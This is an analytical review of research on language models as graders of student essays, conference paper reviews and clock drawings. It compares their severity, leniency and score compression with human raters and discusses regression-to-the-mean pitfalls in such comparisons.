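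Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen marked each Portuguese essay three times. Eleven of them also marked each English essay three times, because Claude Sonnet 4 was no longer available. The table shows each model's average gap from the human marks, with the English gaps averaged over the four sets.

| Grader | Portuguese gap (points out of 1,000) | Correlation with human marks, Portuguese | English gap (% of the score range) |
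|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | −19.1 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | −11.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 | −21.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | −55 | 0.49 | −16.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | −21.7 |
| Nova Pro | −63 | 0.51 | −16.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −101 | 0.51 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −127 | 0.55 | −17.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | 0.52 | −31.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | −17.8 |
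| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | −21.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | −18.4 |

The most lenient and most severe graders differ by 219 points on the same Portuguese essays, more than one 40-point step on every criterion, but their correlations with the human marks are almost the same, at 0.50 and 0.53. Someone choosing a grader by correlation would pick Claude Opus 4.6, which marked 147 points too low.

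No model was lenient on any of the four English sets. On individual sets, the models' marks were below the human marks by 1% to 42% of the score range. The two trained people differed from each other by only 0.7% to 1.0% of the range. That comparison makes people look slightly too consistent relative to the models, because the most and least severe of eleven graders will usually be further apart than two raters. Sunkavalli makes a fairer comparison using standard deviations, and the models' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the trained pair's.

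A grader's severity in Portuguese was a poor guide to its severity in English. Llama 3.3 70B, the only lenient grader in Portuguese, was the fifth most severe of eleven in English. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most severe in Portuguese but in the middle of the group in English. The two collections differ in scale, rubric, genre and markers as well as language, so these results don't show that language caused the changes.

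Two other pre-registered tests gave weaker results. Subtracting each grader's severity changed the order of some graders ranked by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), but no swap was larger than chance could produce. The test could detect only differences above about 0.11 in QWK, so smaller effects remain possible. Sunkavalli also tested for the halo effect that Thorndike described. The models first appeared to show more of it than trained people did, but a second comparison on the same essays and criteria reversed that result. He regards the question as open.

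### Repeats, reworded rubrics and new versions

Repeating a grader's marking made its scores more stable but not more accurate. The stability of an average over k runs is

stability = variance between essays / (variance between essays + variance between runs / k)

For the average grader on the Portuguese essays, the variance was 13,716 between essays and 1,877 between runs. Stability was therefore 0.88 with one run and 0.96 with three. Nine of the twelve graders reached 0.80 with one run, and the other three needed two. Much of the variation between runs came from temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output. Setting it to zero removed between 38% and 100% of that variation and changed the average mark by no more than 9 points.

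None of this removes severity, which is the same in every run. After averaging three runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still had a root-mean-square error of 243 points. This is a typical size of error that gives large errors extra weight, and it splits into two parts:

error² = average gap² + variance of the gaps

Removing the average gap of 189 points leaves an error of about 153, the smallest of the twelve. The same calculation for Llama 3.3 70B, whose average gap was only 30 points, reduces its error from 183 to about 180. By this measure, the most severe grader was the closest to the human marks once its average severity was removed.

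On the English essays, Sunkavalli compared each model's error with the error between the two trained human graders. The best model's error was slightly smaller than the second grader's on one set, at 2.63 marks against 2.74. It was larger on the other three sets, and nearly twice as large on one of them, at 3.54 against 1.88.

Rewording the rubric changed the graders' order of severity only slightly in Portuguese but substantially in English. With an independently written paraphrase, about 3 of the 55 pairs of graders switched order in Portuguese and about 12 in English, as estimated from rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.56. On one English set, the gap between the harshest and mildest graders shrank from 33% of the score range to 26%. The graders still differed greatly in English, but which of them was harshest depended partly on how Sunkavalli had phrased the rubric.

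Severity also changed between versions of a model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, which had marked 45 points higher than Sonnet 4. Nova 2 Lite marked 125 points higher than Nova Lite, Llama 4 Maverick 71 lower than Llama 3.3 70B, and Claude Opus 4.6 19 lower than Opus 4.5. All five changes were larger than chance would explain, and they had no consistent direction. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups, its students' writing would appear to decline by about three-quarters of a standard deviation.

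QWK clearly changed in four of the five cases, contrary to Sunkavalli's prediction that new versions would change severity but not QWK. All the models ran on Amazon's Bedrock platform, so a change could come from the model or from the software that serves it.

### Limits of the audit

The audit is a preprint by one independent researcher, who disclosed that language models helped substantially with collecting and analysing the data and drafting the paper. He uploaded the pre-registered plan to a public registry only after collecting the data, so the claim that the plan came first rests on his own records. But he released every score and the raw replies, so other people can check the calculations. The graders had to answer in at most 100 tokens, or roughly 75 words, so they couldn't reason at length before giving a mark. Graders that write an assessment first may differ in severity.

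The human marks for the Portuguese essays are the biggest weakness. They come from websites where students submit practice essays for correction, and the collection doesn't record who marked each essay or how many people were involved. The 219-point spread between the models doesn't depend on these marks, but the number of models that count as lenient does. If the websites mark 60 points higher than official examiners would, perhaps to encourage paying students, five of the twelve models were lenient by the official standard. The English results are much more reliable because the trained raters agreed closely on the level of the marks.

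### Studies with opposite signs

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) also found evidence of severity in five open-weight models, tested on nearly 40,000 essays from three collections. ASAP 2.0 contains essays by American school students, each with one overall mark from 1 to 6. ELLIPSE and DREsS contain essays by learners of English, marked from 1 to 5 on each of six criteria in ELLIPSE and three in DREsS. Each model marked the essays under two prompts, one with only the names of the criteria and one with the full rubric. In all 30 combinations of model, prompt and collection, the model's marks were lower on average than the human marks, by 0.05 to 1.57 marks.

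| | Llama 3.1 70B, names only | Llama 3.1 70B, full rubric | GPT-OSS 120B, names only | GPT-OSS 120B, full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | −0.39 | −0.05 | −1.47 | −0.68 |
| ELLIPSE | −0.66 | −0.83 | −1.57 | −1.49 |
| DREsS | −0.19 | −0.34 | −1.33 | −1.49 |

The full rubric made both models less severe on ASAP 2.0 but more severe on DREsS. Kucia and colleagues suggest that long descriptions of several criteria interfere with each other, though they didn't test this by giving the model one criterion at a time.

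The averages also don't show how widely severity varies between criteria. On ELLIPSE, Llama 3.1 70B with the short prompt was 1.04 marks too harsh on grammar but only 0.12 too harsh on cohesion. On DREsS it was 0.50 too harsh on language and 0.18 too generous on content. Kucia and colleagues think the model may be harsh on grammar because the prompt didn't say who had written the essays. A human marker who knows that the writer is learning English will make allowances, while a model may apply a native speaker's standard. An easy way to test this would be to state in the prompt that the writers are learning English.

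The main evidence of leniency comes from Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*. They took 50 first-year bioscience essays from a British university, each marked by one academic, and had two versions of ChatGPT mark them on seven criteria. The human average was 66.1 out of 100. There were four conditions:

| Condition | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 Instant |
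|---|---|---|
| A: rubric only | +1.2 (not significant) | −3.6 |
| B: rubric only, all essays in one chat | +7.1 | +7.3 |
| C: as B, plus examples of human marks | between +2 and +4 | between +2 and +4 |
| D: as C, plus the markers' feedback | +5.2 | between +2 and +4 |

The headline of Times Higher Education's article on the study, *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026), fits conditions B, C and D but not A, where one model was about right and the other was severe. Condition A is also the closest to what a student does when pasting one essay and a rubric into ChatGPT.

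Some errors on individual criteria and essays were again larger than the averages suggest. GPT-4o was 16.1 marks too generous on content in condition B and 8.0 too harsh on presentation in condition A. Overall marks for single essays ranged from 24 below the human mark to 21 above it. Kay and colleagues estimate that the models would give about 16 marks more than a person to an essay the person marked at 50, and about 13 fewer to one marked at 80. Part of that pattern is regression to the mean, because each essay had only one human mark.

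For exam answers, Shetty, Upadhayaya and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale*, report that people are more lenient than models. They had 23 language models answer 43 essay questions from a mock version of the CFA Level III exam, the last of three exams for investment professionals. GPT-4.1 and one certified human grader then marked all 989 answers. The paper subtracts the model's score from the person's and reports a difference of +5.6 points out of 100, so the signed gap is −5.6. (The 23 gaps in the paper's own table average −5.2.)

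GPT-4.1 gave the same mark as the human grader on about 70% of the answers. Even so, if the exam's estimated pass mark of 65% applied to the essays alone, 15 of the 23 models would pass under the human grader and only 10 under GPT-4.1. The largest gap, −14.1, was on GPT-4.1's own answers, the opposite of what self-preference would produce.

A single average can also hide leniency on some essays and severity on others. OPRAISE's *AI in University Assessment* (2026), from a project led by the University of Cambridge, compared marks from Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with the official marks on 761 psychology essays from three British universities. All three models marked essays several points too high when the human mark was 50 and several points too low when it was 75. They switched from lenient to severe at a human mark between the upper 50s and the low 60s, depending on the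 university.

OPRAISE also confirms that marking essays repeatedly doesn't solve the problem. When the models marked 100 of the essays again over five days, Gemini gave identical marks 99% of the time, Claude 98% and GPT-5.4 84%. The models agreed more with each other than with people, and every pair of models had a QWK above 0.74. Combining the three models' scores couldn't remove the errors they shared, and the combined scores had a QWK of only 0.33 to 0.61 with the human marks.

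### Why the sign differs

Studies differ in too many ways for comparisons between them to settle why one finds leniency and another severity. Comparisons within a study are more useful because they change one thing and hold the rest fixed.

The choice of model always affected the size of the gap between model and human grades, but only sometimes changed whether the model was more lenient or more severe. Sunkavalli's twelve graders used the same prompt on the same Portuguese essays, and some were more lenient than the human graders while others were more severe. In English, all eleven were more severe, as were all five models tested by Kucia and colleagues.

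GPT-5.1 Instant went from 3.6 marks below the academics in condition A to 7.3 above them in condition B, with the same essays, rubric and human marks. This swing of 10.9 marks is the clearest evidence that the set-up can turn a harsh grader into a lenient one. Kay and colleagues speculate that the models recalibrated during the chat and gave higher marks as it went on, but they presented the essays in one fixed order and didn't check whether the marks rose. Running the essays again in reverse order would distinguish this drift from a general effect of having many essays in the chat.

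The prompt is also a plausible reason for the severity in the CFA study. Shetty and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 to be a "strict" grader, ruled out subjective partial credit and included a model answer that was usually shorter than the answer being marked. They suggest that the strictness and the short model answers may have contributed, but say they can't confirm either from their data. They used only one grading prompt.

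Changing the prompt seems to affect the average of a model's marks more than how spread out they are. OPRAISE tried 27 prompts for each model, including some that gave the expected distribution of marks and told the model to correct for its tendency towards the middle. Even with the best prompts, every model's marks were less spread out than the human ones.

Sunkavalli had eleven of his models mark 125 of the Portuguese essays again, giving one overall score out of 1,000 instead of five separate scores. This moved some models' severity by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human marks, or about 140 points, which is enough to turn most of the graders from severe to lenient or the reverse. The number of points on the scale seems to matter less than what the points are awarded for. With the short prompt, Llama 3.1 70B was more than three times as severe on ELLIPSE as on DREsS, although both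 use a scale from 1 to 5.

The choice and weighting of criteria can be enough to make a severe grader look lenient. With the short prompt, Llama 3.1 70B's gaps on DREsS were +0.18 for content, −0.24 for organisation and −0.50 for language, which average −0.19. If content counted for 80% of the total and the other two for 10% each, the same marks would give a gap of +0.07. ChatGPT's most generous marks in the Cardiff study were also for content, so rubrics that emphasise content may make model graders look lenient.

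Scale also affects how large a gap looks. Students in the Cardiff study typically get between 52 and 75 marks out of 100, so a gap of 7.3 marks is about a third of the range that the markers normally use, even though it seems small next to a gap of 1.04 on a scale from 1 to 5.

**Quality of the work.** Because of compression, the same model could appear lenient at a university with weaker essays and severe at one with stronger essays. This probably explains some of the disagreement between studies, but not the Cardiff result. The Cardiff essays averaged 66.1, above the point where OPRAISE's models became severe, but the models still gave higher marks than the academics in seven of the eight combinations of model and condition.

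Compression does not explain the CFA result either. If GPT-4.1 were compressing its marks, it would have given the weakest answers higher marks than the human grader did. But it gave a mark of 31.5 to those answers, which came from Llama 3.1 8B, while the human grader gave them 38.9. A regression of GPT-4.1's averages for the 23 models on the human grader's averages has a slope of about 1.05, so the averages show no compression, though the marks for individual answers still could.

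Human markers disagree enough that the choice of marker could decide whether a small gap between model and human marks looks like leniency or harshness. In *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026) examined the marks that 80 trained raters had each given to the same 140 English essays. Agreement on the overall mark was only 0.30 by Krippendorff's α, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Only 12 of the 80 raters had acceptable infit on all eleven marks they gave, and agreement among those 12 was 0.58. Removing the other 68 makes the human reference more consistent, but it doesn't show that the remaining 12 mark at the right level, since a rater can be very harsh and still fit the Rasch model well.

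The choice of human graders can't fully explain the gaps between model and human marks. In Sunkavalli's English data, replacing one trained rater with the other would move the models' gaps by about 1% of the range, while the models averaged 12% to 31% below the human marks. A harsher or milder set of academics would move all eight Cardiff gaps by the same amount, which could turn some negative gaps positive but wouldn't remove the difference between conditions A and B.

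The CFA result is much more vulnerable because it rests on one grader. If that person marks five or six points higher than most certified graders, GPT-4.1 is about as severe as they are. Having two or three more certified graders mark a sample of the same answers would show how much of the gap is due to the model.

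## Detecting compressed scores in reviews of research papers

Compression is easier to study in peer review than in exam marking, because several people usually rate each paper on the same scale. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) also publishes the reviews of rejected papers, so researchers can compare a model's ratings with human ratings on both weak and strong papers.

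### Tests for compression

The simplest test is to compare a histogram of the grader's scores with a histogram of the expert grades for the same papers. If the expert grades run from 1 to 10 and nearly all the grader's scores are 6 or 7, the grader is probably compressing. A narrow histogram alone is weak evidence of compression, since papers of similar quality should get similar scores.

A researcher can also count how many of the permitted scores the grader uses. This count depends heavily on the number of ratings. If people and a model both give the top score to 1% of papers, a set of 1,200 human ratings will almost certainly include some top scores, but a set of 300 model ratings will have a 5% chance of including none.

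The ratio of standard deviations puts a number on the difference between the histograms:

spread ratio = standard deviation of scores / standard deviation of expert grades

In the four-work example, the ratio is 1 for Grader A and 0.25 for Graders B and C. Each work's expert grade should come from one person, because averaging several people's grades reduces the spread. If true quality and rating error both have a variance of 1, single human ratings have a standard deviation of 1.41, while averages of four ratings have a standard deviation of 1.12. A model whose scores also had a standard deviation of 1.12 would look uncompressed compared with the averages, although its spread is only 0.79 times that of a single reviewer.

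A normal spread doesn't mean that the scores follow quality. A grader that gave the four works 4, 8, 2 and 6 would have a spread ratio of 1 and no idea which works were good. The slope of the grader's scores on the expert grades catches this, because

slope = correlation × spread ratio

and that grader's correlation and slope are both 0. A low slope can therefore come from a narrow range of scores, from a poor ordering of the works, or from both. Reporting the spread ratio and the correlation separately shows which.

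The signed gap by quality band is the most useful test for anyone who has to act on the scores, because it shows how large the error is on weak and strong work. For Grader C, the gap averages +1.5 on the two weaker works and −1.5 on the two stronger ones. Deciding which works are weak is difficult. Researchers can make works weaker by inserting errors, but they have to sort ordinary papers by human ratings, which contain errors of their own.

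### Regression to the mean

Suppose the average paper deserves a 5, and true quality and rating error have equal variance. Reviewer 1 gives a paper a 3. The paper may really be two points below average, or it may be a better paper that Reviewer 1 underrated. If both quality and error are normally distributed, the best estimate is

expected quality = average + reliability × (rating − average)

With equal variances the reliability is 0.5, so papers that get a 3 from Reviewer 1 deserve a 4 on average. A fair Reviewer 2 will give them an average of 4 and appear a point too lenient. On papers that Reviewer 1 rated 7, the same reviewer will average 6 and appear a point too harsh.

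The table adds a grader that really does compress, with a slope of 0.5 on true quality.

| Reviewer 1's rating | Reviewer 2's average | Grader's average | Grader minus Reviewer 1 | Grader minus Reviewer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 4.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 6 | 5.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

Comparing the grader with Reviewer 1 makes its error look three times as large as it is. Sorting the papers by one human rating and measuring the gap against a different one fixes this. Reviewer 2's errors did not affect how the papers were sorted into bands, so they cancel out on average, and the last column shows the true gap for the papers in each band.

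Papers in the "3" band deserve a 4 on average, so the bands are still less extreme than their labels. A researcher can recover the grader's slope by dividing the rise in the grader's average score across the bands by the rise in Reviewer 2's average. In the table, that is 1 divided by 2, or 0.5, which is the slope the grader was given.

Sorting papers by the average of several ratings and comparing the model with that same average reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With four reviewers, the reliability of the average rises to 0.8, but a fair grader would still look 0.4 points too lenient on papers whose average is two points below the mean.

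The remedy also requires the two reviewers' errors to be independent. If their errors correlate at 0.2, perhaps because they discussed the papers, Reviewer 2 averages 3.8 on the papers that Reviewer 1 rated 3. A fair grader would average 4 on those papers, so it would look 0.2 points too lenient.

### People who use a model to write reviews

In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) analysed more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from ICLR and NeurIPS in 2024 and 2025, and from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They used word frequencies to estimate how much of each paper and review a language model had written, and classed those above 15% as assisted. At ICLR 2025, about 27% of the reviews and 3% of the papers were assisted.

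A reviewer who used a model may have copied its rating, changed it, or chosen their own and used the model only to polish the prose. These data therefore measure the leniency of people who use models, which is very different from the leniency of a model working alone.

Sharma and colleagues sorted the ICLR papers by quality using the rating from one randomly chosen human review of each paper, then compared the remaining reviews. Reviewers who used models were somewhat generous to weak papers. When the held-out rating was 3 or lower, their scores averaged about 0.4 to 0.5 points above those in human reviews, on a scale from 1 to 10. The difference was close to zero for medium and strong papers.

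The study also looked at 10,945 papers that had at least one review of each kind. On papers written without a model's help, assisted reviews averaged 0.24 points higher than human reviews of the same paper. Since the papers are the same, the gap can't be due to assisted reviewers getting better papers, but some of it could be due to differences between the reviewers. People with little time or experience may be both more likely to use a model and more reluctant to give low ratings, in which case part of the gap would exist without the model.

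When reviews of the same paper were compared, model-assisted reviewers scored human-written papers 0.24 points higher than unassisted reviewers did, and model-assisted papers 0.34 points higher. The difference of 0.10 was not statistically significant. In the raw averages, the gaps were 0.25 and 0.63 points, which had made it seem that assisted reviewers favoured assisted papers.

Compression explains most of the drop in the apparent preference for assisted papers. Assisted papers made up 6.2% of the papers with a held-out rating of 3 or lower, but only 2.2% of those rated 8 or higher. A reviewer who is generous to all weak papers will seem to favour any group that contains a lot of them. Mistaking this for bias is a common error in studies of bias, and the same reasoning would apply to an essay grader that seemed to favour students from a weaker school.

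Some favouritism could still exist. Each quality band contained only 29 to 173 assisted papers, too few to detect a small preference. A regression on medium-quality papers did find about half a point of extra leniency toward assisted papers, though it compared different papers with each other.

An analysis of only accepted papers would have missed the leniency. On accepted ICLR papers, assisted reviews of human-written papers gave scores 0.05 points lower than human reviews did. About 95% of the NeurIPS and ICML papers in the data were accepted, because those conferences don't publish rejected papers by default, so finding no leniency there is little evidence of how reviewers treat weak submissions.

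### Reviews by GPT-4o alone

Sharma and colleagues then had OpenAI's GPT-4o review several hundred of the 2025 papers without human involvement. The prompt contained the conference's guidelines and no instruction to be lenient or harsh. They avoided the newer GPT-5 because its training data might have included the real reviews.

| Papers | Scale | Gap on human-written papers | Gap on assisted papers | Gap on human-written papers as a share of the range |
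|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR, all | 1–10 | +1.62 | +2.25 | 18% |
| ICLR, accepted | 1–10 | +0.71 | +0.67 | 8% |
| NeurIPS | 1–6 | +0.38 | +0.41 | 8% |
| ICML | 1–5 | +0.76 | +0.77 | 19% |

GPT-4o was lenient everywhere. Its gap on human-written ICLR papers was 1.62 points, nearly seven times the 0.24-point gap for people who used a model. Those people either lowered the model's ratings or never asked it for a rating.

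GPT-4o's ratings were also severely compressed. When the researchers sorted the papers by a held-out human review, GPT-4o's average rating stayed between 6 and 7 in nearly every band, while the human ratings rose with quality. The paper says GPT-4o's individual ratings fell almost exclusively in that range, but the chart shows only averages. ICLR's scale allowed only 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10, and a mixture of 6s and 8s would produce the same chart. Either way, GPT-4o gave weak and strong papers about the same rating on average, and that rating was above the usual borderline. Its ratings of its own confidence were even less informative, because almost all of them were 4.

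The compression also shows up in the difference between assisted and human-written papers. Over the two years, human reviewers rated assisted ICLR papers about a point lower than human-written ones (4.15 against 5.12). The gap between GPT-4o's scores and the human ratings was 0.63 points larger for assisted papers, so GPT-4o must have marked them down by only about a third of a point. Among accepted papers, where the two groups had similar human ratings, the gap was about the same for both.

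The fall in the gap from 1.62 on all ICLR papers to 0.71 on accepted ones partly reflects how papers are selected, so it isn't a clean measure of compression. Conferences accept papers partly because their reviewers rated them highly, so some accepted papers had lucky reviews. A fair new reviewer would rate those papers lower, which lowers the gap on accepted papers even if the grader doesn't compress its scores. The held-out comparison doesn't have this problem.

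ICLR's reviewers can read each other's reviews and change their ratings during the discussion, and only the final ratings are public. Between 75% and 81% of ratings stay unchanged, but the changes tend to bring reviewers closer together. This makes the held-out review a slightly better predictor of the other human ratings than it should be. GPT-4o took no part in the discussions, so the comparison probably exaggerates its leniency on weak papers a little. This effect is unlikely to explain why GPT-4o's average ratings barely differ between the weakest and strongest papers.

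GPT-4o's gap on ICML was 19% of the range, as large as on the full ICLR sample, even though nearly all of ICML's public papers were accepted. This suggests that leniency isn't confined to weak papers. The wording of each rating may affect the gap, since the three conferences use different scales and guidelines.

### The same model as a harsh decision-maker

GPT-4o was much harsher when it had to make the final decision. At ICLR, a senior reviewer called an area chair reads the reviews of a paper and writes a meta-review that recommends acceptance or rejection. Sharma and colleagues gave GPT-4o all the reviews of 230 papers and asked it to write the meta-reviews. It recommended accepting 44 of the papers (19.1%), while the conference had accepted 107 (46.5%).

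GPT-4o agreed with the conference's decisions on 72.6% of papers, but this rate doesn't show the direction of its errors. In all 63 disagreements, GPT-4o rejected a paper that the conference had accepted.

This result is consistent with GPT-4o's generous ratings because the tasks are different. As a reviewer, GPT-4o rated the paper itself, while as a meta-reviewer it had to decide whether other people's criticisms were serious enough for rejection. Human area chairs know roughly how many papers the conference will accept and how good a paper with a given set of ratings usually is. Sharma and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o lacked this context and took the labels on the rating scale too literally. Telling it the acceptance rate would be an easy test of that explanation.

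Area chairs who used a model were slightly more likely to accept papers than those who didn't. Among papers with the same average rating, disagreement and subject area, assistance was associated with an increase of 0.214 in the log-odds of acceptance, which would raise a 50% chance to about 55%. The published confidence interval, from 0.204 to 0.224, is too narrow to be right. With about 19,000 papers, the usual formula can't give a margin of error below about 0.06. The effect probably isn't zero, but the estimate is much less precise than the published interval implies.

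People with a model were more generous than people without one in both roles. The model alone was much more generous in one role and much harsher in the other, so a researcher can't estimate the effect of giving reviewers a model by testing only the model. The area chairs may also have used models mainly for acceptances, which usually need less argument than rejections.

### Earlier comparisons

Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, had GPT-5-mini review 1,441 papers from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022. Its ratings averaged 6.86, compared with 5.70 for human reviewers. For ICLR papers with a human average of 3.5, its ratings were 2.48 points above that average, and for those with a human average of 7.5, they were 0.34 points below.

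These band results exaggerate the compression because the study sorted papers by the same human averages that it compared with the model's scores. The resulting regression to the mean raises the apparent gap on weak papers and lowers it on strong ones, so it can't explain the overall gap of 1.16 points.

In the study, GPT-5-mini gave 479 of 500 rejected papers a rating of at least 5, which the researchers counted as acceptable. They set that threshold low enough for at least 95% of the papers accepted as posters to pass on their human ratings. Many rejected papers could also have passed on their human ratings, so the 479 can't all be attributed to the model's leniency.

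A test of different prompts shows how a researcher can remove leniency and leave compression behind. GPT-5-mini's ratings were distributed as follows:

| Prompt | Rated 3 | Rated 5 | Rated 6 | Rated 8 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example paper for each rating | 3% | 15% | 32% | 50% | 6.8 | 1.4 |
| No examples | 1% | 2% | 31% | 66% | 7.3 | 1.1 |
| Instruction to be tough | 7% | 13% | 73% | 7% | 5.8 | 1.0 |

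The averages and standard deviations can be calculated from the percentages. Asking the model to be tough lowered the average to 5.8, close to the human average for the two conferences, but nearly three-quarters of the papers then got a 6. Anyone who checked only the average would wrongly conclude that the tougher prompt had fixed the grader. The prompt with example papers produced the widest spread of scores, but also a higher average. With all three prompts, the model gave 1s and 10s too rarely for them to appear in the table.

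Yu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?*, compared human and model ratings for soundness, presentation, contribution and confidence. On NeurIPS 2022 papers, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all gave higher ratings than people did. The human reviews predate ChatGPT, so a language model is very unlikely to have influenced them. The researchers told each model to make the same overall recommendation as a real reviewer, so the study can't show whether the models would have recommended too many papers. It does show that they rated papers more favourably than people who reached the same verdict.

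### Newer models on ICLR 2026 papers

More recent models differ from each other more than these results suggest. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on 300 submissions to ICLR 2026. A third had been rejected, a third accepted as posters, and a third accepted as oral presentations, a higher honour. The researchers matched the groups by topic and removed any sign of the decision from the files. Each model reviewed each paper once and rated it 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10.

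| Median rating | People | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Poster | 5.33 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Oral | 6.5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

Gemini was clearly lenient in all three groups, and it gave 16 rejected papers an 8. GPT-5.4 and Claude did not differ significantly from people on rejected papers or posters, but they rated oral papers lower than people did. None of the models gave a 0 or a 10, and none gave posters and oral papers scores that differed statistically significantly, although people did.

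The human column contains the average rating of each paper, while a model could give only even numbers. The closest a model could come to a human average of 5.33 was 6, so the difference of 0.67 on posters may be due entirely to rounding.

The decisions that define the groups also depend on the human ratings. A paper usually becomes an oral presentation because its reviewers liked it, so a new human reviewer would probably rate the oral papers a little lower than the original reviewers did. This weakens the evidence that GPT-5.4 and Claude were harsh on oral papers. Defining the groups this way also gives the human ratings an unfair advantage in separating posters from oral papers.

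But regression to the mean strengthens two of the other results. Gemini looked lenient on oral papers, where the effect should make a fair reviewer look harsh. The effect should also make a fair reviewer look lenient on rejected papers, but GPT-5.4 and Claude did not. If anything, they were slightly severe on weak papers, whereas GPT-4o was lenient on weak papers among the 2025 submissions.

There is a problem with the size of the sample. The paper compares accepted and rejected papers with the Mann–Whitney test, which counts how often a paper from one group outscores a paper from the other. The published results can't come from 200 accepted and 100 rejected papers, because the counts don't match the p-values. They do match 100 accepted and 50 rejected papers, so the analysis may have covered only half of the sample. On that assumption, a randomly chosen accepted paper beat a randomly chosen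 rejected one, counting ties as half, in these shares of comparisons:

| People | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 79% | 75% | 69% |

All three models scored noticeably above the 50% expected from a grader that ignored quality. Gemini was both the most lenient and the worst at telling accepted papers from rejected ones. The human reviewers' 92% is inflated because their ratings helped determine the decisions, but the comparison among the models is fair.

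The medians of GPT-5.4 and Claude fell by two points between accepted and rejected papers, as the human medians did. This doesn't establish that newer models have mostly overcome GPT-4o's compression, because the two studies used different papers, prompts and rating scales, and Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez didn't test GPT-4o. Running GPT-4o on their papers, with bands based on a held-out human review, would show how much of the improvement is real.

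### Sorting essays by a separate rater

The essay audit described earlier illustrates how much the choice of design matters. Sunkavalli found an average gap of +62 points on the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays and −216 points on the strongest fifth, a difference of 278 points. Each essay had only one human score, so he had to use it both to sort the essays and to measure the gap.

A rough calculation suggests how much of this is an artefact. The human scores had a standard deviation of about 180 points. The averages of the top and bottom fifths of a distribution are usually about 2.8 standard deviations apart, which is 500 points here. If the human scores had a reliability of 0.7, a fair second marker would place the two groups only 350 points apart, which would account for 150 of the 278 points. Trained raters of the English essays had similar reliability, with marks that correlated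 at 0.62 to 0.77. If the reliability was as low as 0.45, which isn't impossible for scores from practice websites, the whole pattern could be an artefact. Sunkavalli himself treats the figures as upper bounds.

Each English essay had two human marks, which allowed a proper check. He sorted the essays by rater 1's mark and measured the gaps between the models' marks and rater 2's.

| English set | Change in the median model's gap as quality rises | Score range | Result |
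|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.72 marks | 5 | Compression in all 11 models |
| 2 | No clear trend | 5 | None |
| 7 | −3.28 marks | 12 | Compression in all 11 models |
| 8 | +2.04 marks | 25 | Reversed |

On sets 1 and 7, the models were relatively generous to weak essays and harsh on strong ones, and regression to the mean can't be the reason. As a further check, Sunkavalli calculated the same trend for the difference between the two human raters, and on both sets it ran opposite to the models' trend.

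On set 8, which contains long narratives, the models became less severe as the essays improved, so their marks were more spread out than rater 2's. The same models with similar instructions can therefore compress the marks on one assignment and stretch them on another. A school would have to run this test on a sample of its own essays, with two human marks for each.

### Clock drawings and the ends of the scale

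Compression can also occur mainly at the two ends of a scale. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* tested this with the Clock Drawing Test, in which a patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven and a trained person scores the drawing from 0 (unrecognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The main sample had 597 drawings, about 100 for each score, so extreme drawings were common enough that a model would often be wrong if it avoided extreme scores.

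GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that people had scored 0. It gave a 4 to 60 of the 100 drawings that people had scored 5, and a 5 to only 22. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet showed the same pattern more strongly, and it also appeared in a separate set of drawings from Thailand.

Some errors toward the middle are unavoidable, because a grader can't score a drawing below 0 or above 5 and so can only miss inward at the ends of the scale. The study also sorted the drawings by the same human label that it used to measure the errors. A vision model that the researchers had trained on thousands of human-scored drawings is therefore a useful comparison, since it faced the same limits and labels. GPT-5 made errors toward the middle on 34.0% of the drawings, and the trained model did so on 25.6%. GPT-5 also made larger errors on average, so the difference isn't all due to a tendency to score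 toward the middle.

The compression barely affected the slope. GPT-5's slope was only 0.05 below the trained model's, and the confidence interval for the difference extended almost to zero. A grader that moves most 0s to 1 and most 5s to 4 still scores strong drawings higher than weak ones, so its slope stays fairly high. A table of the grader's scores for each human score is a much better way to find this kind of compression.

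The paper argues that GPT-5 can recognise extreme drawings but is reluctant to give them extreme scores. This is convincing at the bottom of the scale, where GPT-5 gave a 0 to about a third of the drawings that people had scored 0 but to only two of those they had scored 1. It is less convincing at the top, where GPT-5 gave the top score to 26 drawings that people had scored 4, slightly more than the 22 it gave it to among those they had scored 5. A grader that recognised the best drawings but was reluctant to give 5s would save them for those drawings, so GPT-5 seems not to have distinguished 4s from 5s.

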